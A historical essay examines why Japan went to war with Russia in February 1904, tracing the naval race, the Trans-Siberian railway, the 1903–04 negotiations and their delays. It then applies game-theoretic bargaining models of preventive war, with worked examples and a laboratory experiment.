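Kottom (2025), in *Japan's Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*, states that Japan assumed the Baltic fleet could not reach Port Arthur before October 1904. The paper, a short commentary for an American naval think tank, cites no document for this claim, but the date fits the building schedule. The fleet did not leave the Baltic until that October. Kottom calls the Japanese attack preemptive, although wanting to use a naval lead before it disappears is a preventive motive.

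Outsiders could follow the naval race even more easily than the railway. On 1 August 1903 the China Overland Trade Report (1903), a newspaper for merchants on the China coast, compared the two fleets under the heading "The chances of war". It rated the Japanese fleet more formidable in construction and armament. But it also reported that the Russians had two submarines, with four more due within days, and predicted that these would tip the balance. The submarine story is doubtful, but it shows that foreign residents already thought the next delivery could change the naval balance.

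The US War Department concluded after the war that the naval situation set the date of the attack. The foreign officers who inferred this knew where the ships were but had not seen the Japanese government's papers. Ōyama's report of 1 February, as Zorikhin summarises it, compares land forces and doesn't mention warships, but this is only weak evidence against the War Department's conclusion, because Ōyama was presenting the army's case as chief of its staff. The timing also fits the naval explanation better than the railway one. The *Oslyabya* was weeks away, while the track around Lake Baikal was months away and a strong line at least a year.

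Japan's purchase of two armoured cruisers in Italy, the *Kasuga* and the *Nisshin*, explains part of the timing. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, the ships had been ordered by Argentina and tested under the Argentine flag, and their 8-inch guns were the same type as those on Japan's other armoured cruisers, which made the ships easy to fit into the fleet. Russia had also been interested in them, but Japan bought them at the end of December 1903. They left Genoa in early January with hired crews.

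The cruisers *Nisshin* and *Kasuga* reached Japan on 16 February, eight days after the attack, and joined the main fleet only in April. If war had broken out while they were still in Genoa, Italy as a neutral would have had to hold them, and in the Mediterranean or the Red Sea they might have met the Russian battleship *Oslyabya*. Their purchase therefore gave Japan a reason to wait through January, but by the first week of February they had reached Singapore and were out of danger. The purchase cannot explain why Japan wanted war, since the talks were already going badly when Japan bought the ships.

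Japan's shortage of money, by contrast, was a reason to want a short war or none at all, and it set no deadline for attacking. Fighting soon made some financial sense, because keeping the army and navy ready was expensive and Japan could not hope to match Russian shipbuilding for long. But a war would cost far more than readiness, and Japan would have to borrow abroad to fight it. Japan attacked before it had secured a loan, and Takahashi Korekiyo, vice-president of the Bank of Japan, set out to raise the money only after the fighting had begun. He attributed his eventual success to good luck, while Suzuki Toshio, whose research Kato surveys, credits the merchant banks' worldwide network. In either case, ministers could not have counted on a loan in January 1904.

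Ice had a clearer effect on the timing of an attack. Vladivostok was ice-bound for about four months of the year, according to *Naval and Joint Operations of the Russo-Japanese War*, a paper in the archives of the US Naval War College. A winter attack would therefore come when ice hampered the Russian cruisers there and the Baikal ferries were out of service. Japan gained little from the loss of the ferries, though, while the Manchurian line restricted Russian rail traffic more than the lake crossing did.

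Ice also limited Japan's options. The General Staff's plan of August 1902 was to land the main army at Nampo, a port in north-western Korea, but in the frozen season the troops would have to use Incheon, which was farther south and a longer march from Manchuria. If Japan attacked in February, the northern ports would thaw soon after the first troops landed. The plan shows that the staff considered ice when choosing where to land, but not that ice determined the date of the attack. Lake Baikal and the harbours freeze every year, so ice could have been just as good a reason to attack in February 1905.

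The British alliance did more than any other factor to make war possible, but it put the least time pressure on Tokyo. It gave France, Russia's ally, a strong reason to keep out, and it still had nearly three years to run. Neither government was trying to leave the alliance, and they renewed it in 1905, well before it was due to expire. Zorikhin thinks Japan meant to use the treaty to put pressure on Russia in negotiations over Korea. Nish and Oyama (2008), in *On the periphery of the Russo-Japanese war, Part 111*, reject the old suspicion that Britain pushed Japan into the war, arguing that the British government kept to a policy of neutrality both before and during the fighting.

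### Why war, and why in February

These pressures worked on different timescales, and much of the confusion in popular accounts comes from treating them as one. The railway and the growth of the Russian garrisons would have taken a year or more to turn the balance on land. A Japanese general in 1903 could conclude from this that the quarrel over Korea should not drag on until 1906, but not whether to attack in February, May or September.

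Several circumstances that changed within weeks help explain why Japan attacked in February. The two cruisers were past the dangerous part of their voyage, and the *Oslyabya* had not yet reached Port Arthur. In January the army's planners had pressed for an early start while the navy asked for time to prepare, but by February the navy was ready. The telegram about Alekseev's powers had just arrived, and Tokyo no longer expected a useful answer from the talks.

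War in early 1904 depended on two Russian weaknesses, one in the railway and one at sea. If Russia had been able to run seven military trains a day in 1903, Japan would have had much less hope of beating the Russian army before it grew too large, and Japan's leaders might well have accepted a worse bargain in Korea. If the four new battleships had reached Port Arthur in 1903, Japan could hardly have risked sending an army across the sea, even with the railway as weak as it was. The naval weakness was going to disappear sooner, so it better explains the date of the attack.

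The weak railway and the narrow lead at sea do not explain the quarrel itself, since they would have mattered little to Tokyo if Russia had left Manchuria on schedule and kept out of Korea. Komura expressed "grave concern" about Manchuria in a July 1903 telegram that the Japanese Government later printed, but a government planning a preventive war would have said much the same.

### The leaders who still hoped for a settlement

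Most of the papers that mention the railway were written by soldiers, who did not make the decision for war alone. Prime Minister Katsura Tarō, himself a general, and Foreign Minister Komura Jutarō needed the support of the genrō, the elder statesmen who advised the emperor.

Itō Hirobumi had favoured an understanding with Russia for years, and in late 1901 he went to St Petersburg to seek one while his own government was negotiating the alliance with Britain. At home he led the Seiyūkai, which held more than half the seats in the lower house. He and his fellow genrō Inoue Kaoru stood for financial caution and conciliation towards Russia. In July 1903 Itō became head of the Privy Council, the emperor's formal advisory body, and had to give up the party leadership. According to Kato, the historian Itō Yukio believes the Seiyūkai's policy might have kept Japan out of the war if Itō Hirobumi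 had stayed as leader. Itō Yukio also criticises Ian Nish for giving this group too little weight, which he attributes to Nish's reliance on published sources.

As prime minister, Itō arranged the expansion of the army with Kawakami in 1896, so he was willing to arm against Russia while he looked for terms. Chiba Isao found that Yamagata, Katsura and Komura, whom older histories grouped together as men who actively sought war, also hoped for an agreement until the end of 1903. It is therefore too simple to put Itō in a peace party and everyone else in a war party. Chiba's finding also undermines the strongest version of the preventive explanation, in which the leaders had decided to fight before the railway was finished and negotiated only for show.

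Zorikhin disagrees, maintaining that from 1902 the Japanese government based its defence and foreign policy on the assumption that war with Russia was inevitable. He and Chiba differ partly because they used different documents. Zorikhin relies heavily on General Staff papers and intelligence reports, and a general staff has to plan for war whether or not its government wants one. Chiba worked on the proposals that Japan and Russia exchanged and on the meetings of the genrō, which are better evidence of what the men who had to agree to the war thought. Even so, a minister could hope for a settlement and also fear the future, because if he expected Russia to be stronger in two years, he had good reason to want an agreement now.

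Other historians point to different causes. Lone (1989), in *General Katsura Tarō and the Japanese Empire in East Asia, 1874-1913*, treats Japanese expansion as a way of keeping order at home by turning social tensions outwards. On this view, Japan's leaders had reasons to expand whatever the balance of power with Russia. But those reasons existed throughout Katsura's career, so they cannot explain why war came in 1904. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Russo-Japanese War*, see a failure of bargaining in which the two sides missed an obvious trade. If they are right, the railway may have made that failure more dangerous without causing it.

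The public was more impatient than the cabinet. From the spring of 1903 a popular movement complained that the government would not commit to war. Members of the Seiyūkai and law professors at Tokyo Imperial University demanded that Russia leave Manchuria as the treaty required. Kato observes that the public debate was about Manchuria, while the government's private discussions were about Korea. Some in the army saw a danger in this. Ugaki Kazushige, an officer stationed in Germany who later became army minister, wrote in his diary that the European powers would think the quarrel was only about Korea, to Japan's disadvantage. The worry was partly practical, because powers that did not approve of Japan's cause might not lend it money.

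On 21 December 1903 the cabinet made two decisions, which Katsura described in a letter to Yamagata. It would pursue the Manchurian question through diplomacy as far as possible and would not go to war over it. On Korea, it would explain its revised proposal to Russia once more and, if Russia refused, impose its demands by war as a last resort. In Kato's summary of the letter, war depended on Russia's answer on Korea, and no deadline was tied to the railway. Seven weeks before the attack, the ministers were still prepared to accept a Russian presence in Manchuria, including the railway, if they got the terms they wanted in Korea.

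## What Japan and Russia offered each other in 1903 and 1904

### Manchuria for Korea

In December 1903, Japanese ministers still hoped for a bargain that was several years old, in which Japan would leave Manchuria to Russia and Russia would leave Korea to Japan. Komura had suggested it in July 1900, when he was Japan's minister in St Petersburg and the Boxers had just shown how hard the Manchurian railway was to protect. Each country would have a free hand in its own sphere and guarantee the other's trade there. Tokyo sent him a draft treaty, but Nish found that Komura sounded out Count Lamsdorff, soon to be confirmed as Russia's foreign minister, and then advised against presenting it. Sergei Witte, the finance minister, saw no need to give up Russia's stake in Korea for the sake of Manchuria.

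Itō came closer to a deal in St Petersburg in December 1901. He offered guarantees that Japan would respect Korea's independence, would not use Korean territory for military purposes against Russia, and would build nothing on the coast that could close the straits between Korea and Japan. Witte told him that in return for those promises, Russia would not object to anything else Japan did in Korea. But in his written answer, Lamsdorff also wanted freedom of action in the Chinese territory along Russia's border and a zone in Korea that Japanese troops would never enter. Itō thought the two sides could settle these details, but Katsura replied that Japan had given other powers assurances about Manchuria and could not drop them even to secure Korea.

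In August 1902 Kurino Shinichirō, the new Japanese minister in St Petersburg, sketched similar terms, including a joint promise not to use any part of Korea for military or strategic ends. He had no authority to offer this, and the points Komura sent him in November left out Itō's guarantees. Nish concludes that Japan's terms became stricter as the country grew stronger, especially after the alliance with Britain.

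On 21 April 1903, two weeks after Russia missed the second deadline for leaving Manchuria, Katsura and Komura met Yamagata and Itō at Murin-an, Yamagata's villa in Kyoto. By the usual account, which relies heavily on Katsura's later recollections, the four men agreed to recognise Russia's leading position in Manchuria and to insist on Japan's in Korea, even at the risk of war. The conference before the emperor on 23 June took a harder line, resolving to secure Japan's supremacy in Korea and to keep Russia's activities in Manchuria within the limits of its treaties with China. Nish reads this as implying that Russian troops could not stay in Manchuria, which left Japan's negotiators little room to compromise.

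Japan caused the first delay. Itō had argued for a milder policy at the conference, the cabinet resented his interference, and Katsura resigned on 25 June. He did not return to office until 15 July, so Komura's telegram proposing talks went out five weeks after the conference had decided on them.

### Seven proposals in five months

*The Russo-Japanese Conflict* (Asakawa, 1904) reprints the proposals from the Japanese cabinet's published correspondence, with commentary. Asakawa, a Japanese historian at Dartmouth College in the United States, wrote during the war and thought Japan had the better case, but readers can check his comments against the reprinted proposals.

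Kurino handed Lamsdorff Japan's first proposal on 12 August 1903. Its terms favoured Japan. Russia would recognise Japan's "preponderating interests" throughout Korea and its exclusive right to advise and assist the Korean government, including with military help. Japan would recognise Russia's special interests in Manchuria, but only in railways. Both would respect the territorial integrity of China and Korea. Either could send troops to protect its interests, but only as many as needed, and would have to withdraw them afterwards. Russia would also have to let a Korean railway continue into southern Manchuria.

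Baron Rosen, the Russian minister in Tokyo, delivered the reply on 3 October after consulting Alekseev at Port Arthur. Russia accepted that Japan's interests in Korea were preponderant, but limited Japan's advice and assistance there to civil administration. Japan could send troops with Russia's knowledge. Neither country was to use any of Korea for "strategical purposes" or build coastal works that threatened the straits. Northern Korea would be a neutral zone closed to both armies. Japan was to recognise Manchuria and its coast as entirely outside its sphere of interest. Russia's proposal was as one-sided as Japan's, because Russia would have kept a say in Korea while Japan gave up any say in Manchuria.

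Historians disagree about where the neutral zone began. The political scientists Philip Streich and Jack Levy give the 38th parallel, but the Russian drafts of 3 October and 11 December give the 39th, and Russia did not change the line in January. The 39th parallel passes close to Pyongyang. The 38th is about 110 kilometres farther south and would have brought the zone to within about 50 kilometres of Seoul. Asakawa estimated that even the smaller zone covered nearly a third of Korea.

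Komura and Rosen then held a series of meetings, and on 30 October Japan offered a compromise. It accepted that Russia's special interests in Manchuria went beyond railways, and promised not to fortify the Korean coast in a way that threatened the straits. It asked that the Korean and Manchurian railways be free to meet at the Yalu. Japan would declare Manchuria outside its sphere of "special" interest, and Russia would do the same for Korea. Japan also accepted a neutral zone, but wanted it to extend 50 kilometres on each side of the border, so that half would be in Manchuria. It still wanted Russia to respect China's territorial integrity and to accept Japanese military assistance to Korea.

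Russia's second reply, on 11 December, left out Manchuria and repeated the demands for a neutral zone north of the 39th parallel and a ban on strategic use of Korean territory. Asakawa treats the reply as a step backwards, but the text he prints in a footnote shows that Russia also made concessions. It accepted Japan's wording on sending troops to Korea, dropped the conditions that Japan send them with Russia's knowledge and recall them, and agreed that the railways could meet at the Yalu. On these points, the drafts support the finding of Hirono Yoshihiko, whose work Kato surveys, that Russia gradually reduced its claims in Korea.

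On 21 December Komura told Rosen that an agreement had to cover Manchuria, and Kurino gave Lamsdorff a written version two days later. Japan now wanted no neutral zone, not even the narrow strip it had proposed, and no ban on strategic use of Korea beyond the one on coastal works. In return it dropped the explicit mention of military assistance and asked for a right to give "advice and assistance" on Korea's administration in general. Komura presented Manchuria's inclusion as essential, so Russia could not have learned from him that the cabinet had decided that same day not to fight over it.

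Russia's third reply reached Tokyo on 6 January 1904. Russia accepted the new wording on advice and assistance, which conceded one of Japan's main demands in Korea. It also offered a clause letting Japan and other powers keep the rights they held in Manchuria by treaty with China, except the right to establish settlements (districts in the open ports set aside for foreign residents). Russia made this offer on the condition that Japan accept both the neutral zone and the ban on strategic use. Russia claimed that Japan had already agreed to the ban, but Komura denied this.

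The exception for settlements soon caused a new difficulty. On 11 January, China's commercial treaties with Japan and the United States were ratified, opening Mukden and two towns near the mouth of the Yalu to foreign trade. Russia was therefore asking Japan to give up a right in Manchuria that China had just granted it.

Japan made its last proposal on 13 January. Dropping the word "special", it agreed that Manchuria was outside its sphere of interest, provided Russia respected China's territorial integrity there and declared Korea outside its own. It asked only for the same treatment as other powers on settlements. It again rejected the neutral zone and the ban on strategic use. The table compares each side's opening terms with the last terms it delivered before the break.

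| | Japan, 12 August | Russia, 3 October | Russia, 6 January | Japan, 13 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Japan preponderant, with sole right to advise and assist, including militarily | Japan preponderant, but may assist only civil administration | Japan preponderant, and may assist administration in general | As Russia's January terms, with Korea outside Russia's sphere |
| Manchuria | Russia's special interests limited to railways; China's integrity respected | Outside Japan's sphere | Outside Japan's sphere; treaty rights kept, except settlements | Outside Japan's sphere; China's integrity and all treaty rights respected |
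| Neutral zone | None | Korea north of the 39th parallel | The same | None |
| Military use of Korea | No general ban | No strategic use; no coastal works threatening the straits | The same | Ban on such coastal works only |

### Where the positions stayed apart

By mid-January both governments accepted Korea's independence, Japan's preponderant interests there, Japan's right to advise the Korean government and send troops, and free passage through the straits. Japan had also accepted that Manchuria was outside its sphere. They still disagreed on five points: China's territorial integrity in Manchuria, the settlements, a declaration that Korea was outside Russia's sphere, the neutral zone, and the strategic use of Korea. The last two were the most dangerous because Japan's cabinet was prepared to fight for Korea.

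Lamsdorff told Kurino that Russia did not want Korea used for strategic purposes against it. Promising this would have been a bigger concession for Japan in 1904 than in 1901, when Itō offered it, because Russia still had its army in Manchuria after the dates set for withdrawal. A ban on using Korea for "strategical purposes" could have been read to rule out Japanese garrisons, supply depots and military railways there, while Russia would have accepted no limit on its forces across the Yalu.

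Russia defended the neutral zone as a way to avoid misunderstandings, and pointed to a similar zone between Russian and British possessions in Central Asia. Asakawa objected that neutralising a territory amounts to holding it in common, and that one of the two holders may later absorb it, as he thought had happened in Sakhalin. Japan's October version partly met this objection by having each side contribute land to the zone, but Russia never accepted it.

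The dispute over China's territorial integrity was central to the negotiations. Russia held that Manchuria was a matter between itself and China. Komura replied that he was asking Russia only to repeat promises it had often made, not to concede anything there, and that a Russian occupation of Manchuria would be a constant threat to Korea. If he was right about the threat, giving way in Manchuria would endanger whatever Japan gained in Korea. Kato thinks the Japanese government also overlooked how attached some Russians were to Korea.

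### The slow replies

Russia took much longer than Japan to reply each time. The table shows the number of days between one side presenting its terms and the other answering. Japan's third proposal is dated to Komura's interview of 21 December.

| Terms presented | Answer | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 12 August | Russia, 3 October | 52 |
| Russia, 3 October | Japan, 30 October | 27 |
| Japan, 30 October | Russia, 11 December | 42 |
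| Russia, 11 December | Japan, 21 December | 10 |
| Japan, 21 December | Russia, 6 January | 16 |
| Russia, 6 January | Japan, 13 January | 7 |
| Japan, 13 January | None before Japan broke off relations on 6 February | 24 |

Japan was waiting on Russia for 134 of the 178 days, or three-quarters of the time. The two governments spent about two weeks of the first wait arguing over where to talk. Japan wanted St Petersburg, where the Russian foreign ministry was, but on 23 August Lamsdorff insisted on Tokyo, partly because the negotiators would need Viceroy Alekseev's local knowledge. After that, Russia's answers had to pass between ministers in St Petersburg, Alekseev in Port Arthur and Rosen in Tokyo. Lamsdorff told Kurino that reconciling Alekseev's views with the ministers' was one cause of the last delay. This arrangement could have added weeks of delay even if nobody in Russia was stalling.

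The Japanese government took a darker view. While it waited for the first reply, the Russian minister in Peking made new demands of China: a promise not to hand any port in Manchuria to another power, and permission to station troops along the Sungari River. On 8 October, five days after Rosen delivered the reply, the final deadline for Russia to evacuate Manchuria passed with no sign of withdrawal. Russia was also sending reinforcements to the Far East. The Japanese government later put them at 19 warships and more than 40,000 soldiers between April 1903 and the outbreak of war, though that count comes from a wartime statement defending the attack.

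Waiting also cost Japan money. Asakawa reports that by January imports of raw materials had fallen, trade with Korea and northern China had declined, and the fishing industry was at a standstill. Komura warned on 13 January that further delay would be "extremely disadvantageous to the two countries". Kurino pressed for an answer four times between 23 and 30 January. In the note that broke off the talks, Komura complained of repeated delays "without intelligible reasons" and of military activity that he thought incompatible with peaceful aims.

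These complaints fit the preventive explanation, but neither Japan's four proposals nor the final note mentions the gap at Lake Baikal. Komura would hardly have told Russia about his interest in the gap, even if he was watching it.

### The reply that arrived too late

Russia was preparing an answer when Japan broke off relations. By the Russian government's account, a special conference met on 28 January to consider Japan's terms, and on 2 February the tsar ordered officials to draft instructions for Rosen. The next day Lamsdorff's ministry telegraphed the text to Alekseev and, to save time, directly to Rosen as well.

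At eight in the evening on 4 February, Lamsdorff told Kurino that the answer was on its way. He then said that, in his personal opinion, Russia wanted an independent Korea, free passage through the straits, no strategic use of Korea against Russia, and a buffer region between the two powers. Kurino thought the official reply was probably the same in substance. His report reached Tokyo at 5.15 in the afternoon of 5 February. Komura had sent the notes breaking off relations at two o'clock, and Japan's leaders had made their decision the day before.

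Asakawa thought that Russia's reply contained substantially the same points as its earlier ones. But Count Cassini, the Russian ambassador in Washington, claimed in an American magazine in May 1904 that Russia had also offered new assurances of China's sovereignty in Manchuria. Asakawa was struck that Lamsdorff had not mentioned this to Kurino. Neither man is a safe guide to the full text, because Cassini was defending his government in wartime and had good reason to make its terms look generous, while Lamsdorff gave only a rough outline. If both were right, as they may have been, Russia had given way on Manchuria, over which the Japanese cabinet had decided not to fight, but not on Korea.

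The Russian government also accused Japan of keeping the reply from Rosen. On 12 March it said that the telegram to Rosen was not delivered until the morning of 7 February, although Alekseev had been sent a telegram at the same time and had answered it the same day. It concluded that the Japanese had held Rosen's telegram for two days. But on 20 February it had said that Alekseev reported on 5 February that Rosen already had the reply. Both statements can be true only if Rosen received a copy by another route, perhaps from Alekseev. Japan had already denied stopping Russian telegrams on the Danish cable, the line in question.

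A telegram sent on 3 February could have reached Tokyo before the decision of the 4th if there had been no interference, since Kurino's report of the 5th took only about five hours. Rosen might still have had to wait, because Lamsdorff expected that Alekseev could make changes. Japan's leaders had some reason to expect an answer soon. Kurino's dispatch of 28 January had mentioned 2 February as a possible date, but on 30 January and again on 1 February Lamsdorff refused to commit himself to a date.

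Even if Russia's reply had arrived earlier, the terms Lamsdorff described would probably not have ended the crisis. Three weeks before, Japan had asked Russia to drop the neutral zone and the ban on strategic use, and Lamsdorff was still defending both. An earlier reply might have allowed more time for talks, especially if Cassini was right about Manchuria. But a settlement would still have required one side to give way on Korea. Japan could have returned to the guarantee Itō offered in 1901, or Russia could have settled for the ban on coastal works. Nish doubts that Japan's diplomatic language in these months meant much, because the government was already determined to fight as a last resort. But a government that is ready to fight may still prefer an acceptable offer, and Russia did not present one to Japan before 4 February.

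## Whether a Russian promise could have settled the dispute

If Russia's reply had reached Tokyo in time and granted everything Japan asked for in January, Japan would have got what it wanted in Korea, but Russia would have kept improving the railway and sending battleships east. In two or three years, a stronger Russia could have reopened the Korean question, and Japan would have been less able to refuse. Premise 4 of the preventive explanation is that no Russian promise could have removed this danger. Political scientists have worked out when such promises fail, and the conditions are narrower than popular accounts of the war imply.

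### Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

Both sides lose something in a war, so there is normally a division of the prize that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war.

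The same holds for other odds and costs. If one side wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides a and b (as shares of the prize), both prefer any peaceful split that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b. Such splits exist whenever war costs either side anything.

Fearon's result assumes that there is one true chance of victory, even if the two governments estimate it differently, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided. Indivisibility is a poor explanation for the failure of the talks, because the Japanese and Russian drafts had divided Korea both by territory and by function. Governments can also pay each other when a prize is hard to divide. Fearon mentions that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

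Fearon also criticises the usual argument for preventive war. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and more later. He finds that either private information, which is relevant to Russia's misjudgement of Japan, or the commitment problem could prevent such a bargain.

### When a promise fails

A small model shows how large the shift has to be. Let the prize be control of Korea and Manchuria, worth 1 a year to a country that holds all of it. Each year Russia, the rising side, proposes a division, and Japan accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good. Four quantities matter:

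- p1 is Japan's chance of winning a war fought this year.
- p2 is its chance in any later year, after Russia has grown stronger.
- c is Japan's cost of war, spread evenly over all future years and measured as a share of the yearly prize.
- d is Japan's patience, meaning the value today of receiving 1 next year. If d is 0.9, Japan would accept 0.9 now instead of 1 in a year's time.

If Japan fights now, it can expect p1 − c a year on average. An income of 1 a year forever is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), so fighting now is worth (p1 − c)/(1 − d).

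If Japan keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, or 1. From next year Russia has to offer only enough to stop Japan from fighting then, which is p2 − c a year. Russia can promise more than that today, but nothing will oblige it to pay once it is stronger, and Japan knows this. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p2 − c)/(1 − d). Multiplying both values by (1 − d) gives the condition for war:

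**p1 − c > (1 − d) + d(p2 − c)**

If p1 = 0.5, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.1 + 0.9(p2 − 0.1). The right side is less than 0.4 if p2 is below about 0.43, so a fall of only seven percentage points in Japan's chances is enough to bring war.

Only the even starting odds have any basis in the history of 1904. Estimates in Tokyo varied, but Fearon notes that few Japanese leaders, apart from junior officers, seem to have been highly confident of victory. The other values are illustrative. For example, a cost of 0.1 a year adds up to one full year of the prize, but nobody in 1904 made such a calculation.

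### One large fall and ten small ones

Now suppose that Japan's chances will drop from 0.5 to 0.2 in a single year. The right side of the condition becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, well below 0.4, and Japan fights. To prevent this, Russia would have to give Japan 3.1 in the first year, more than three times the whole prize. Russia would gladly do so if it could, because peace on those terms would be worth 6 to it over the long run, while a war at even odds and the same cost would be worth 4. But Russia has only one year's prize to hand over, and it cannot make up the difference with a promise.

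If the same fall takes place in ten yearly steps of 0.03, there is no war. Russia has to offer Japan 0.67 of the prize in the first year and 0.03 less each year until the offer reaches 0.40 in the tenth. From the eleventh year on, Japan receives 0.10 a year. Each offer leaves Japan as well off as fighting would, and none is larger than the prize. Japan ends up as weak as in the first case, but it never loses so much in one year that Russia cannot compensate it.

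A single large milestone can therefore be more dangerous than slow growth to the same level. The result depends on patience, as the next table shows using the same p1 and c.

| Patience (d) | Japan fights if p2 is below | One fall from 0.5 to 0.2 | Ten falls of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | No fall is large enough | Peace | Peace |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | War | Peace |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | War | Peace |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | War | Peace |
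| 0.98 | 0.49 | War | War |

An impatient government cares mostly about this year, so Russia can avert war with a generous initial concession. A very patient government fights even when the decline is slow, because it cares about the permanent loss. Whether the decline takes one step or ten therefore matters only if the government's patience, d, is between about 0.67 and 0.95.

The thresholds also depend on which side makes the offers. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining side makes them, so it can keep everything that both sides save by avoiding war. In the example, if Russia's cost of war is also 0.1, Japan would later receive p2 + 0.1 a year instead of p2 − 0.1, and it would fight only if p2 were below about 0.23. The sudden fall to 0.2 still brings war, but a fall to 0.3 no longer does. So a Japanese general who assumed that a stronger Russia would leave Japan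 as little as it could had much more reason to fight than one who expected hard but fair bargaining.

Powell's general rule does not depend on the order in which the two sides make offers. He defines the bargaining surplus as everything there is to divide, minus what each side could secure by fighting. If power shifts by more than this surplus from one period to the next, the bargain collapses even though both governments know all the facts.

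A commitment problem differs from a misunderstanding in that better information can make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, whose government had been unsure how much Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. If Japan faced an equally strong commitment problem, a full and accurate report on Russia's plans for the railway would have made war more likely.

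Even so, the model cannot explain why war came in one crisis and not in another like it. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) replies to Fearon that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads. Japan's long-term prospects looked much the same in October 1903 as in February 1904, yet its government kept negotiating for most of that time.

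### Shifting power in the laboratory

The model assumes that rising powers break their promises and that declining powers expect this. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) tested whether people behave that way. In February 2011, 70 students at Harvard played a bargaining game on computers. Each student acted as a national leader in a crisis and faced a new, anonymous opponent in each round. They were paid 50 cents a point for nine randomly chosen rounds and earned just under $20 on average.

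Two countries, A and B, bargained over a prize of 10 points in a two-stage game. They were equally strong in the first stage, so a war would split the prize 5–5. A was stronger in the second, so a war would split it 7–3 in A's favor. Each side would also lose 2 points in a war at either stage, leaving B with 3 points if it fought in the first stage and 1 if it fought in the second. A first made a demand. If B accepted, the game moved to the second stage, where A stated its demand again and B could accept or fight.

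Quek had the computer hold A to its first demand in half the rounds and let A ask for more in the second stage in the other half. Some students knew how many points their opponent would lose in a war, while others knew only that the loss would be between 0 and 4 points. The table shows the share of games in the first ten rounds that ended in war.

| | Opponent's cost known | Opponent's cost hidden |
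|---|---|---|
| A held to its first demand | 17% | 23% |
| A free to change its demand | 63% | 55% |

Overall, 59 per cent of the games without enforcement ended in war, compared with 20 per cent of those with it. After five rounds, Quek switched the rules for everyone. War immediately rose from 22 to 67 per cent among the students who lost enforcement and fell from 63 to 25 per cent among those who gained it. Hiding the cost of war made no significant difference.

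The details match the reasoning behind the model. Without enforcement, 82 pairs got through the first stage peacefully, and A then broke its word in 93 per cent of them. Most of the Bs had expected this, since 89 per cent of the wars without enforcement broke out in the first stage, while B was still as strong as A.

Quek acknowledges that his subjects were students playing for small sums, not statesmen deciding on a war, though he suspects that higher stakes would strengthen the effect. A more important difference for 1904 is that B's only reward for keeping the peace in the first stage of the game was a promise about the second, whereas in the model above Russia could hand over the whole prize for a year. Even with only a promise on offer, about four in ten games without enforcement ended peacefully, although the theory predicted war every time. Quek also tested only one size of shift,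 in a single step, so the experiment does not show whether ten small steps would have kept the peace.

Quek does offer a relevant historical case. During 1941 the United States was steadily rearming, which threatened Japan's position in the Pacific. Then in August it imposed a total embargo on oil, which Japan had to import to keep its forces running. Quek compares the records of Japan's top-level meetings before and after the embargo and finds that the leaders soon moved to an active policy of war. The steady growth of American strength had not given them such a sharp sense of decline. However, the embargo was also a hostile act in itself. Quek also chose the case because it contained a sudden shock, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

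### How fast Japan was declining in 1904

The tightest limit on rail traffic was on the Manchurian line, where capacity had been rising for years. On land, Japan therefore faced something closer to a series of steps than to the single large step in the model, although the track around Lake Baikal at first looks like one.

With d at 0.9, Japan can tolerate a first-year fall of less than seven percentage points in its chance of victory. A decline from 0.5 to 0.2 would therefore have to take at least five years. Kuropatkin thought two or three years of work would leave Japan with little chance of success. The model predicts war if that meant a fall of 0.3 in three years, or ten points a year, but peace if it meant a fall of 0.15, or five points a year. We can't tell from the record of trains and battalions which figure is right, because nobody can convert seven trains a day into a probability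 of victory that precisely.

Naval power was due to change more abruptly. The arrival of Russia's four new battleships could have cut Japan's chances sharply within a few months. Under the model, the ships therefore explain why waiting was dangerous at least as well as the railway does.

The model also assumes that the winner of a war keeps the prize for good, which was far from certain. Japan had no plan to conquer Russia, so even after a defeat Russia could still have finished its railway, built more ships and fought again. A peace treaty signed after a war could therefore have the same commitment problem as one signed to avoid a war. Fighting could protect Japan only if victory took away some of Russia's means of growing stronger. The Treaty of Portsmouth did this by giving Japan Port Arthur and the southern branch of the railway, neither of which Japan had asked for in the negotiations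 of 1903 and 1904.

Powell also describes a way that war can start without a shift in power. Two states may have to spend so much each year on deterring each other that fighting once to remove the threat looks cheaper. In the example, war costs the two countries a combined 0.2 a year. If each had to spend 0.12 a year on arms to keep the peace, or 0.24 in total, and the winner of a war could stop spending, no division of the prize would be better for both than fighting. Japan found it expensive to keep its forces ready, but a victory over Russia's eastern forces could not end its need for an army, so the argument only partly applies to Japan.

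### Territory that makes its owner stronger

In the simple model, the prize is income, like the $100 in Fearon's example. But Korea and Manchuria could also be used as bases for fighting. Russian troops in southern Manchuria stood on the border of Korea, and Japanese troops in Korea would stand on the border of Manchuria. Giving up such territory weakens a state in the next round of bargaining, so its rival can ask for more. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967.

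According to Powell, a later paper by Fearon showed that if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side keeps giving way, even though it could lose everything one piece at a time. War requires a place whose capture changes the balance abruptly, such as a mountain pass or a river line. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of the value of what is at stake, control of that place has to raise its owner's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. He considers such a large jump less plausible than the small ones that rivers and ridges usually produce.

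The same 25-point threshold applies to surprise attacks. A state that keeps negotiating gives up the advantage of striking first and leaves its rival free to take it. In Powell's analysis, if war again destroys a fifth of the value, this advantage prevents a bargain only when a country's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if its enemy does.

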